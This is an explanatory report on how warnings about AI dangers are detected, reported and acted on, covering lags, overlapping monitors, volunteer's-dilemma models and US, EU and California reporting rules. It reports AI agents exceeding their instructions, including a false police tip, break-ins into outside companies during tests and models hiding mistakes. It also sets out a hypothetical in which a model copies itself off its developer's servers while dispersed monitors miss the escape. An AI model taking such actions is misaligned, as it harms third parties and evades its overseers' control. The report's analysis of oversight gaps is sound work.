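# Who raises the alarm about AI: divided monitoring, overlapping monitors and delayed warnings

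## How a sign of danger becomes an alarm, and where it can stall

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies now train models that write software, use websites and carry out long tasks with little human supervision. Some of these models have acted outside their instructions, and some could help people do serious harm. Several kinds of organisation watch for signs of either problem: developers, government institutes, outside evaluators that test models, forecasters and international panels. The word *monitor* covers all of them, whatever their legal status.

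A *signal* is an observation that might indicate danger but that no one has yet judged. Most turn out not to. A signal becomes an *alarm* when someone passes it to a person or body able to act and says they should act. The *owner* of a signal or alarm is the named person or body responsible for passing it on or responding to it. Many signals about AI have no owner, because few monitors are required to warn anyone and few bodies are required to respond to warnings.

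### Four steps and three lags

A signal leads to action only if someone notices it, recognises what it may mean and tells a person who can do something about it, and that person then acts. This sequence resembles an earlier one that the social psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley proposed for witnesses to an emergency. As EBSCO's *Bystander intervention and social psychology* summarises it, a witness must notice the event, interpret it as an emergency and accept responsibility for doing something, and two more steps come between that decision and actually helping. Organisations need a separate step for telling someone, because the body that sees a danger often has no power to stop it.

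The delay can be divided into three lags. The *detection lag* runs from the event until a monitor notices it. The *notification lag* runs from then until someone tells those affected or those able to act, and the *response lag* runs from that notification until someone acts. Recognition has no separate lag, so if a monitor takes a month to understand evidence it has on file, that month counts toward the notification lag.

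A small incident from 2026 shows why detection and notification lags need to be measured separately. On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, sent an invented tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the model was performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and that its instructions ruled out logins and purchases but not submitting forms. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The detection lag was therefore 72 days and the notification lag nine. The police complained of a "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident", which combines the two lags. Almost nine-tenths of the wait came before Anthropic discovered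 the tip, so even a rule requiring same-day notice would have shortened it by only nine days.

The police website received the tip on the first night, but its spam filter kept the message from investigators. Nobody in the department learned until October that an AI model had written it. Hoefer (2026) concludes from this episode, in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, that an AI incident has at least three different clocks.

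Within one case, noticing a problem can take far longer than responding to it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how contractors at outside vendors obtained a key to Anthropic models that their work did not require. The route stayed open for several weeks until an outsider's tip revealed it in April 2026, and Anthropic closed it within 90 minutes of learning of it. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security firm Mitiga writes that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, but a reader can't tell from that total alone whether OpenAI was slow to detect the breach or slow to report it.

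Public health has better measurements. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) covers 41 outbreaks and other health events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. The 7-1-7 target allows seven days from the emergence of a threat to its detection, one day from detection to notification, and seven more for officials to complete a set of early response actions, such as starting an investigation and confirming the cause in a laboratory. An event counts as detected on the date any source or system first recorded it, and as notified on the date someone first reported it to a public health authority "responsible for action".

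Detection met its target in 54% of the events, notification in 71% and response in 49%. Only 27% met all three. Detection was most often delayed because health workers did not suspect the disease, notification because someone failed to report it, and response because money and supplies came late. The countries chose which events to review, so these shares describe only the selected events. A larger study from Thailand, *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*, covered all 1,435 events that met national criteria between January 2024 and June 2025. There, 85% of events met the detection target, 73% the notification target and 83% the response target, and half met all three. Notification was the strongest step in the five-country study and the weakest in Thailand, so warnings do not stall at the same step everywhere. In both studies, at least half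 of the events missed one or more targets, even though each target was met in about half of the events or more.

Under the health definition, the time to notification runs until the news reaches an authority responsible for action. A monitor of AI that publishes a worrying result, or mentions it to a colleague at another laboratory, has not yet notified anyone under this definition.

### Four duties

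"Reporting" an AI incident covers at least four separate obligations, though discussions often treat them as one. A law or contract can impose any of them without the others.

| Duty | What it requires | Step it supports |
|---|---|---|
| To look | Collect evidence and have someone examine it | Notice |
| To report | Inform a designated authority | Tell |
| To warn | Inform the people or organisations at risk | Tell |
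| To respond | Contain the danger, or give reasons for not acting | Act |

The duty to look comes first because a duty to report applies only to what somebody has seen. If nobody reads a company's logs, the company can comply with a reporting rule and have nothing to report. Members of the US Congress faced this issue in 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office asked whether anyone had collected network logs of the test environments and "who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them". The office also complained that Anthropic's earlier reply had not said whether anyone observed unusual activity before 23 July. That omission does not prove that nobody was responsible for reviewing the logs.

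Reporting and warning have different recipients. In the Philadelphia case Anthropic notified both the White House and the police, but it could have notified only one of them. A government may not know whom to warn when it receives a report, and warning victims gives them no control over the developer's next test. Three US agencies published voluntary practices in October 2026 that treat these acts separately. According to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, one practice covers coordinating with affected parties, another notifying government and a third sharing information with the public. The Mitiga executive objects in TechRadar that the document addresses organisations that train or evaluate AI agents and leaves out those that the agents harm. The objection is fair about whom the document advises, although the practices do ask developers to notify the parties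 whose systems an agent compromised.

Reporting a danger does not guarantee a response. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, warns against assuming that a mandate to report creates the capacity to act on reports. The forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It has an interest in the matter, because its members would have to file such reports, and the brief argues for narrow, precise triggers. The point about capacity holds regardless, because a body without staff can't act on the reports it receives. Staff alone will not always be enough. Participants in a workshop held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warned that failures of AI agents may unfold faster than people can react, and asked for clear responsibilities across vendors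 and other partners, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

None of the four duties covers recognition. It is hard to see how a law could order someone to understand what they are looking at, but definitions can help. The US practices define a "control incident" as significant uninstructed action by an AI agent that compromises its operator's limits or oversight, and a "near-miss" as an event that did not become an incident but presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. An engineer who knows these categories is more likely to see that a strange log entry belongs in one. The Frontier Model Forum would leave most near-misses to voluntary sharing, on the ground that broad mandatory triggers produce so many trivial reports that the important ones are hard to find. That concern is reasonable, but near-misses are the earliest signals, and nobody would have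 to report most of them.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes systems through which companies, users, victims and others who know of an incident can report it to the institutions that oversee AI products. Opening reporting to people other than developers allows more people to raise an alarm, but each of them can also assume that somebody else already has.

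### Fragmentation and redundancy

*Fragmentation* means different monitors see different parts of a risk and nobody has the job of putting the parts together. *Redundancy* means two or more monitors watch for the same thing, so one can catch what another misses. A group of monitors can be redundant for one danger and fragmented for another.

An invented example shows how divided monitoring can miss a danger. A developer notices that somewhat more data than usual left its computers on three nights in March, and its network team attributes this to backups. A cloud company notices that a new customer paid in advance for powerful processors and uploaded a very large encrypted file over three nights, which customers often do. An outside evaluator finds that the developer's newest model can rent a server and move files to it without help, and records this in a table of test results. Someone who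 had all three facts and compared the dates and amounts of data would suspect that the model had copied itself to a computer outside the developer's control.

Suppose that the initial chance of such an escape was one in a thousand, and that each fact is five times as likely if the model has escaped as if it has not. One fact alone raises the chance to about 0.5%, and few security teams would wake anyone for that. If the facts are independent of one another, the three together multiply the odds by 125 and raise the chance to about 11%, which would justify waking many people. Each monitor judged its own evidence correctly, but the alarm failed because no one combined the three facts.

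In another version of this case, the developer, the cloud company and the evaluator all receive the same log, which shows the model uploading its own files to an outside server. The developer's engineer assumes that the security team has already called the government. The cloud company sees that the developer also has the log and considers it the developer's business. The evaluator has signed a confidentiality agreement and supposes that the other two, who know more, must have reported it. A week passes and nobody has raised the alarm. All three noticed the activity and recognised the danger, but the sequence stalled at the third step because none of them took responsibility for reporting it.

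The remedy for the first of these failures can cause the second. Sharing information would have helped in the first case but not in the second, where everyone already had it. If every monitor receives every fact but nobody is made responsible for acting, a fragmented group becomes a redundant one whose members can all wait for each other. The Frontier Model Forum describes a related problem, in which information fails to reach those who need it because nobody has been clearly designated to receive it or act on it. Redundancy can also fail when every monitor reports, through *common-cause failure*, in which one fault makes several supposedly separate monitors fail together. For example, three evaluators who use the same flawed test may all report, promptly and in good faith, that nothing is wrong.

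### Why a monitor that knows may say nothing

The silence in the second story could have either of two causes, which call for different remedies. One is *diffusion of responsibility*, a psychological effect in which each party feels less obliged to act because others could act instead. *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968) is the classic account. When several people witness an emergency and cannot see how the others are reacting, the pressure to act falls on no one in particular, any blame will be shared, and each can assume that someone has already called for help, so that a second call would be "only redundant". Darley and Latané had the impression that the people in their experiment who failed to report a stranger's seizure were still in conflict about what to do, rather than indifferent or decided on staying out of it.

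*Free-riding* arises from incentives and can happen even when no one is confused. Everyone at risk benefits from a warning, but the party that gives it bears the burden, so a party that expects another to speak may deliberately keep quiet. The burden can be substantial for an AI developer. Hoefer points out that a candid report may record exactly what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety researcher. Game theorists study a simplified version of this situation called the *volunteer's dilemma*, in which one party must bear a burden for all to benefit and each prefers that another does.

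In practice, diffusion of responsibility and free-riding overlap, since Darley and Latané themselves thought that bystanders had less to lose by not helping when others were present. The distinction still matters for designing a remedy. Telling one person "this is yours to report" should reduce diffusion considerably. But a free-rider already knows it could report, and will keep waiting until it has more to lose by staying silent or less to lose by speaking up.

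Diffusion and free-riding explain why people fail to act, while the *problem of many hands* concerns who is responsible for the outcome. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) named the problem in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, where he described how so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible. He rejected the usual answers, which place responsibility on the hierarchy or on the group as a whole, and argued for judging individuals by what they caused and what they willed. By that standard, the three bodies in the invented cases that each had one harmless-looking fact can plead ignorance, but the three that had the damning log cannot.

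Responsibility is also divided among teams within single companies. Swaminathan and Danks examined what happens when one group builds an AI system, another tests it and a third secures it. They worry that the tasks in NIST's framework for managing AI risk do not match how companies divide the work, so every team sees some duties as someone else's job. The testers can say that they did not build the system, and the builders can say that their task was only to make it function. Their argument is conceptual and does not measure how often this happens, but it means that a developer that looks like one monitor from outside may be several, with gaps between them.

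Does dividing the monitoring of advanced AI among so many bodies delay warnings, and if so, at which of the four steps? When several monitors watch for the same danger, do they catch more signs of it than one would alone, or do they mostly wait for one another?

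## What each AI monitor can see, and whom it must tell

Laws and contracts partly determine who raises the alarm, because they decide in advance which monitors may look at a model and whom they must tell. By December 2026, developers of the largest models had to report certain incidents to authorities in California and the European Union (EU). The EU's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act against those developers, had two weeks to evaluate any formal alert from a panel of scientists. Both duties are narrow, and most monitors have no comparable duty.

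### Who can look, and with whose permission

The table shows the position as of December 2026. CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is the US government's testing centre. It was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI.

| Monitor | What it sees | Who grants access | Whom it must tell | What it may order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
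| Developers | Training, internal tests, records of customers' use | Nobody; the systems are their own | California and the EU AI Office, if an incident fits the legal definition | A halt to their own training, tests or sales |
| Developers' employees | Whatever their jobs let them see | The employer | Nobody outside the company | Nothing, unless they hold a senior post |
| UK AI Security Institute | Models that developers share | Developers, by agreement | The government department it belongs to | Nothing |
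| US CAISSI | Models that developers share | Developers, by agreement | The Commerce Department and, informally, the White House | Nothing |
| EU AI Office | Developers' reports and documents, and models it evaluates | EU law | A board of member states, before it acts on an alert | Documents, evaluations, corrective measures, limits on sale in the EU |
| EU scientific panel | Members' own research, and documents the AI Office passes on | The AI Office | Nobody; it may alert the AI Office | Nothing |
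| Outside evaluators (METR, Apollo Research, Irregular) | Models and records that developers share | Developers, by contract | Whoever their contracts name | Nothing |
| Forecasters and trend-trackers (Epoch AI, Forecasting Research Institute) | Published results, public models, survey answers | Mostly nobody; the material is public | Nobody | Nothing |
| International AI Safety Report | Published research | Nobody | The governments that back it, through its reports | Nothing |
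| UN scientific panel | Published research | Nobody | The UN General Assembly | Nothing |

Only the developers and the AI Office can stop anything. The other monitors have to persuade one of them to act, or persuade a government to pass a law.

The outside evaluators have different specialities. METR is best known for measuring the length of tasks a model can finish alone, Apollo Research for testing whether models deceive the people supervising them, and Irregular for testing how well models can hack. Epoch AI tracks computing power and test scores over time, while the Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and practised forecasters. Forecasters may notice that models are improving faster than expected, but they would not normally learn that a particular model had escaped from a test.

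Evaluators see an unreleased model only if its developer lets them. AI companies can limit outside evaluators' access and do without their evaluations, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Evaluators therefore have a reason to be careful about complaining in public, even if no developer threatens to cut them off.

Governments have had similar trouble getting access. The EU sought access to Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, for months before the company agreed in June 2026, The Next Web reports. In the meantime, OpenAI offered the European Commission, the EU's executive, access to a new model. Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. An EU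 regulation in force since 10 August 2026 now covers the technical means by which developers must open their models to evaluation, as the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* explains. A lawyer quoted by The Next Web says blocking an evaluation is "finable on its own". CAISSI and the UK institute have no such law to enforce access and still rely on agreements.

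The same evaluator can also work with both regulators and developers. According to The Irish Times (2026), the Commission hired METR and other specialists to help its regulators spot signs of models evading human oversight. METR also investigates and tests models with the cooperation of companies the Commission regulates. METR may not be free to tell the Commission what it learns under a confidential agreement with a developer, so hiring the same experts does not by itself combine what the Commission and developers know.

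The reporting laws do not cover outside evaluators either. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), written for the Center for European Policy Analysis, reports that Google's Gemini hacked three companies in 2026 while an outside lab was testing it. California and the EU place the duty to report on the developer, so neither requires an outside lab to tell the authorities what went wrong in a test, even though the lab may have a much better view of it.

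Employees often have the best view, and several rules now help them to speak up. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that any OpenAI employee may flag suspected misbehaviour by a model for review, and that an employee who is overruled can go to senior leadership. The AI Office has opened a tool for whistleblowers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. California's law protects employees who work on the most serious safety risks from retaliation if they report a danger. But none of these rules requires an employee who notices something alarming to report it.

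The international bodies are the furthest from any incident. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, a periodic review of research. The UN scientific panel has existed only since March 2026, and its mandate is to synthesise existing research rather than produce its own, according to the *EU Statement* from the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. Its co-chairs update the General Assembly up to twice a year, according to a United Nations transcript. Researchers therefore have to study a danger and publish their findings before the panel can take it up, and the General Assembly may then wait months for the next briefing. That pace suits a slow trend in what models can do, but it would be useless against an agent that is already inside somebody's network.

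### The laws that require a report

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* lists China and the EU as the only jurisdictions that had mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI (models that can do many different tasks) as of July 2025. Three US states have since passed their own laws. According to Fischer and Presta, no US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its agent has broken out of a test.

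| Law | What a developer must report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Essentially the same | 72 hours | Starts at the beginning of 2027 |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Essentially the same | 72 hours | Starts at the beginning of 2027 |
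| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A "serious incident" | "Without undue delay" | In force; the AI Office can enforce it since 2 August 2026 |

The start dates, which come from Fischer and Presta, mean that the 72-hour deadlines covered nothing that happened in 2026. Commentators sometimes cite these deadlines as if they already applied.

The definitions of a reportable incident matter more than the reporting deadlines. California's statute lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is death or injury caused by someone stealing or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The second is death or injury caused by losing control of a model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the statute defines by thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer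 to get around the developer's controls, but this counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

Suppose an agent escapes from a test, breaks into another company's computers and copies some files. If nobody is hurt, the incident does not fit the entries for theft or loss of control, and a few stolen files fall far short of a catastrophe. Only the deception entry might apply. A prosecutor might argue that the agent hid what it was doing. The developer could answer that the agent exploited a badly configured network without deceiving anyone, or that one break-in does not show a greater risk of catastrophe. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has "clearly met that bar". The word "clearly" is fair because the deception entry is open to dispute, but that also gives a developer a reasonable argument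 for not reporting a breakout.

Shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois won't change this, because a deadline applies only to incidents that fit the definition. California's deadlines also start only when the developer discovers the incident, so they don't address slow detection like that in the Philadelphia case.

The EU definition has a similar gap. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents and possible corrective measures, in the words that act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, sets out what counts as serious. An incident or malfunction must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of these harms:

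- death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fischer and Presta think the attack arguably falls outside the definition because it caused none of these harms. But Fried and Sabin report that the agents reached a limited amount of private data. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so a lawyer could try to argue that the definition covers the attack on that ground. DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of the terms vague or undefined, which would help that argument.

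The Commission has tried to widen the definition through guidance that counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but Fischer and Presta point out that the guidance isn't binding. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, and gives developers five days to report one. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, so their commitments under it are probably broader than their duties under the Act.

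The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control among the large-scale risks that developers must address. But if a developer loses control of a model and the model does no listed harm, the Act's definition does not clearly require a report. Regulators could learn from these near-misses without waiting for a harmful incident.

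Companies reported the two best-known incidents to the European Commission despite the narrow definitions. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, according to Fischer and Presta. In late July, days before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, Commission officials said that both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them of their incidents before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The companies may have believed that the law required them to report, or wanted good relations with a regulator that was about to become more powerful. The Commission has also made reporting less risky by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal. This partly addresses Hoefer's worry that candid reports could become evidence against the company, though a plaintiff could still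 use the facts in a report.

### The AI Office's requests, and whether the Act covers tests

The AI Office also requests information itself, and it sent its first formal requests in August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers in the EU, dates them to 24 August, while a law-firm article on Mondaq gives 29 August. In one group of requests, about safety, the Office asked developers how they secure their models, how they monitor models in use, and whether independent evaluators test them. A separate group, about copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies.

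The Commission has not published the names of the companies that received the safety requests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites Euronews, without independent verification, as saying that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office judged them insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, has confirmed that the AI Office sent requests on these topics to providers of the most advanced models, but she did not name the companies in her speech in Dublin on 14 October.

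According to Mondaq, a developer that ignores a request or gives a misleading reply can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. No other outside monitor in the table has powers like these.

Whether it could use them against OpenAI and Anthropic for these incidents is less certain. Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The agents broke into outside systems during tests, so some legal experts hold that the Act did not apply. Punto Informatico reports that a Commission official read the Act differently. The official said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act becomes applicable if a model leaves the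 test environment and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico calls this a broad interpretation and says it could lead to the first legal battles between the Commission and the companies.

The Act's text offers some support to both the Commission and the companies. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission could argue that a test that reaches a real company counts as such testing. But the Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended these break-ins. The companies' argument is weaker for any model already on sale at the time of the test, because the exclusion covers only what happens before a model reaches the market.

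The answer matters for early warning because developers first see what a new model can do during training and testing, often months before release. If the sceptical lawyers are right, a developer would have no duty under the Act to report anything from that period. The Commission's reading would cover escapes that affect the EU market. Neither reading would cover an agent that nearly escaped, or one that escaped onto the developer's own network and went no further.

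### An alert that the scientific panel may send

The Act also gives outside experts a formal way to raise an alarm, through a scientific panel of sixty scientists and other specialists. Their fields include model evaluation, cyber offence and the measurement of computing power, so the panel is one of the few bodies that could combine evidence from different monitors. Its members include Bengio and Marius Hobbhahn, a founder of Apollo Research.

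Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel "may" send the AI Office a *qualified alert* if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the Act's stricter rules. The alert must give the facts and the reasons for it, and may include information that the panel gathered on its own initiative. The Commission, acting through the AI Office, "may" then use its powers to assess the matter. This article alone does not require the panel to report a serious danger it suspects, or the Commission to act on an alert.

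The detailed rules are firmer about the Commission's duties. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires the AI Office to evaluate an alert and decide, within two weeks of receiving a complete one, whether to demand information, evaluate the model or request corrective measures. The AI Office can ask for more information before it decides, and the alert does not count as complete until that information arrives, so a decision could come more than two weeks after the alert was first sent. If the AI Office decides against any measure, it closes the alert.

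This duty requires the AI Office to consider a warning, but not to act on it or explain its decision. The same regulation requires the Office to give reasons when it refuses to let a national authority use the panel's experts or refuses the panel's own request for documents, but not when it closes an alert. The Office must inform the board of member states before it takes measures, but the regulation does not require it to tell the board about an alert it closes without taking any. The Office could therefore close an alert about a serious danger within two weeks without having to tell the panel why.

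It is also hard for the panel to send an alert. At least 31 of its 60 members, a simple majority, must agree. If they need documents from a developer, they can only ask the Commission to request them, although the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) lists requesting information among the panel's powers. A member appointed as *rapporteur*, or lead author, must submit the request with the backing of a third of the panel, and the AI Office may refuse it. If the AI Office agrees, only the rapporteur and two appointed contributors may read the documents, so the rest of the panel would have to vote on an alert without seeing that evidence.

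If a model behaves strangely, more than a month could pass before the Commission decides whether to start looking into it. The AI Office has two weeks to decide on the request for documents, and the developer then needs time to answer. After the vote, the AI Office has another two weeks to evaluate the alert. The panel can move faster if its members already have enough evidence to skip the request.

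The members have no strong incentive to raise an alert. The Commission pays them for tasks that the AI Office requests. They may prepare an alert on their own initiative at any time, but the regulation provides no fee for this. An expert who suspects a danger would have to do unpaid work and persuade thirty colleagues, any of whom could have started the same work. This resembles the volunteer's dilemma, though the sixty people who agreed to serve on the panel may well care more about the outcome than the fee.

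The Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could fully enforce them. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission would rely on the panel's alerts to monitor models during that year. But the Commission did not appoint the panel until 1 June 2026, ten months into that year, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

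No alert from the panel is publicly known. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, last updated on 5 November 2026, records a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control, but no alert. The panel could still have sent one to the AI Office in confidence, because the regulation requires publication of the panel's opinions, recommendations and hearings but doesn't list alerts among them. But it may have had little reason to, because the AI Office already knew about the summer's incidents and had sent its requests by the end of August. An alert would be most useful for a danger that the developer had not disclosed.

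### American duties without penalties

In the United States, the federal government has asked for reports more often than it has required them. Its strongest statement came in October 2026 from the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force named with the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, relays an Axios report that the force regards disclosing and remedying security incidents as a national security obligation for AI companies. The force described this as more than voluntary but specified no penalty or means of enforcement, and the reported statement does not identify a law that creates the obligation. It may still have some effect, since few AI companies would want to openly defy the White House on national security.

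A week later, on 16 October, NIST published the voluntary practices that define control incidents and near-misses, together with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). On reporting, according to the National Law Review, the practices ask developers to do the following:

- meet their existing legal duties to report, including reports of cybersecurity incidents to CISA and law enforcement
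- share further information about control incidents and near-misses voluntarily with CAISSI and a security centre at the NSA
- notify even those victims who were not the agent's final target, and share timelines and transcripts with the people responding on the victims' side

Within eight days, a developer could read in one government statement that reporting was mandatory and in another that much of it was optional. The practices are more useful on what a report should contain. They ask developers to describe and explain the agent's unsanctioned actions and to identify the systems it compromised. This fills a gap, because the legal definition of a cybersecurity incident treats a computer system as the target, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source. The victim of a break-in can describe the damage but often won't know that an AI model caused it.

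The Associated Press reported on 8 November that CAISSI, which would receive many of these voluntary reports, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute is now also CAISSI's acting director. CAISSI's budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. In August, Congress began asking why it had stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems were performing. CAISSI still helped to write the October practices, but outsiders can no longer read what it finds when it tests a model.

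Two former officials told the Associated Press, on condition of anonymity, that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress the centre's findings, while others think that closeness to the president could bring it more prominence and money, and both could be right. Reporting to the White House might get a worrying test result sooner to someone with the authority to act on it, but make it less likely that anyone else hears of the result. If the White House then did nothing, outsiders would have no way to know that there had been a warning.

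In September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to four layers of controls and audits, according to Fischer and Presta. President Trump asked for "tremendous self-policing", and the Associated Press notes that his administration has not said how it will monitor compliance. An audit may show that a company handles incidents badly, but it is a slow way to detect an incident in progress.

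OpenAI has gone further and set itself deadlines. Fried and Sabin describe three tracks for cases in which its models misbehave. OpenAI promises to publish cases within six business days if they are ready for disclosure, and within 12 if they need a minor investigation. Complex cases, which will generally involve other organisations, go on a slower track with no fixed limit. OpenAI says it may issue an initial notice before such an investigation ends, but that legal and security obligations can delay the details.

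The policy applies to behaviour that no state law would cover, such as a model hiding its mistakes, and OpenAI says it favours disclosure even when a case's significance is uncertain. But the policy is slowest where outsiders have the most at stake. A company whose network an agent has entered needs to know within hours, yet its case would probably go on the track without a deadline. Twelve business days is also at least 16 calendar days, slightly longer than California allows for a critical safety incident. OpenAI writes these rules, decides which track each case goes on and can change the rules at any time.

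### Who has to look, report, warn and respond

In the EU, the *duty to look* falls on developers of the most powerful models, who must assess their models' risks and keep track of serious incidents. Nobody outside the companies has to examine any particular model. The AI Office can evaluate one, and the British and American institutes test what developers agree to share.

The *duty to report* also falls on developers alone. It covers a small set of severe harms and perhaps some cases of deception. Employees, evaluators, forecasters and the scientific panel may report a danger if they choose, but some risk losing a job or a contract by doing so.

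No AI law discussed here creates a general *duty to warn* the people at risk. In California and the EU, reports are meant to go to authorities. The October practices call for developers to notify victims, but compliance is voluntary. Other laws sometimes require notification, particularly when personal data leaks, but Fischer and Presta note that most of the reported attacks by AI agents did not expose personal data. A hospital or small firm that an agent has broken into may therefore learn of it only if the developer chooses to tell it or it detects the intrusion itself.

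The *duty to respond* is divided. EU law requires developers of the most powerful models to reduce the risks they pose, and the AI Office must at least evaluate a qualified alert. Businesses that build on someone else's model can complain to the AI Office about a breach of the Act, and according to Mondaq, a well-supported complaint can give the Office grounds to open an inquiry. But none of these laws would require a government to act, or to explain why it had not, if METR published an alarming test result or the UN panel warned the General Assembly that models were becoming uncontrollable.

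Nobody has the job of combining what the different monitors know, either. The AI Office comes closest, because it can demand documents from developers, hire evaluators and receive alerts, complaints and whistleblowers' reports. But its powers apply only to models on the EU market, and it has no right to the findings of CAISSI or the UK institute. In the invented case of the escaped model, the developer, the cloud company and the evaluator could each have obeyed all these laws without telling anyone what they had seen.

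## Models of whether anyone will speak up

Most monitors have no legal duty to warn, so a monitor that has seen a danger usually decides for itself whether to speak. Several mathematical models describe this decision when other monitors have seen the same danger. Their predictions differ on whether an extra monitor makes a warning more or less likely, because they use different assumptions about what each monitor would lose by speaking and what it knows about the others.

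### The volunteer's dilemma

The simplest model is in the sociologist Diekmann's *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). N parties have all seen the danger, and they decide simultaneously, without talking first, whether to speak up. A party that speaks gets U − K, where U is each party's gain if anyone speaks and K, which is less than U, is the speaker's loss from speaking. A party that stays silent gets U if someone else speaks and nothing if nobody does.

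Each party should speak only if it expects no one else to. The game therefore has N stable outcomes in which exactly one party speaks, but the rules don't determine which party that is. If the parties are interchangeable and can't coordinate, the usual prediction is that each stays silent with the same probability q. The parties need not actually choose at random, since q can also represent their uncertainty about one another.

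This behaviour is stable only if speaking and staying silent are equally good, because otherwise everyone would switch to the better choice. A silent party gains U unless the other N − 1 parties are silent too, which happens with probability q^(N−1). So:

U − K = U × (1 − q^(N−1))

Solving for q gives (K/U)^(1/(N−1)). The probability that all N stay silent is q^N, or (K/U)^(N/(N−1)). The table gives the results when a party loses a fifth as much by speaking as it gains from a warning, and when it loses four-fifths as much.

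| Monitors | Each stays silent, K/U = 0.2 | All stay silent, K/U = 0.2 | Each stays silent, K/U = 0.8 | All stay silent, K/U = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 20% | 4% | 80% | 64% |
| 5 | 67% | 13% | 95% | 76% |
| 10 | 84% | 17% | 98% | 78% |

The chance that everyone stays silent rises with the size of the group because each party must remain indifferent between speaking up and staying silent. If K/U is 0.2, this requires a 20% chance that all the others stay silent, whatever the size of the group. In a pair, each party therefore stays silent 20% of the time, and the chance that both do is 4%. In a group of ten, the tenth party is usually silent too, so including it lowers the chance only slightly below 20%. However many monitors join, the chance that all stay silent never exceeds K/U.

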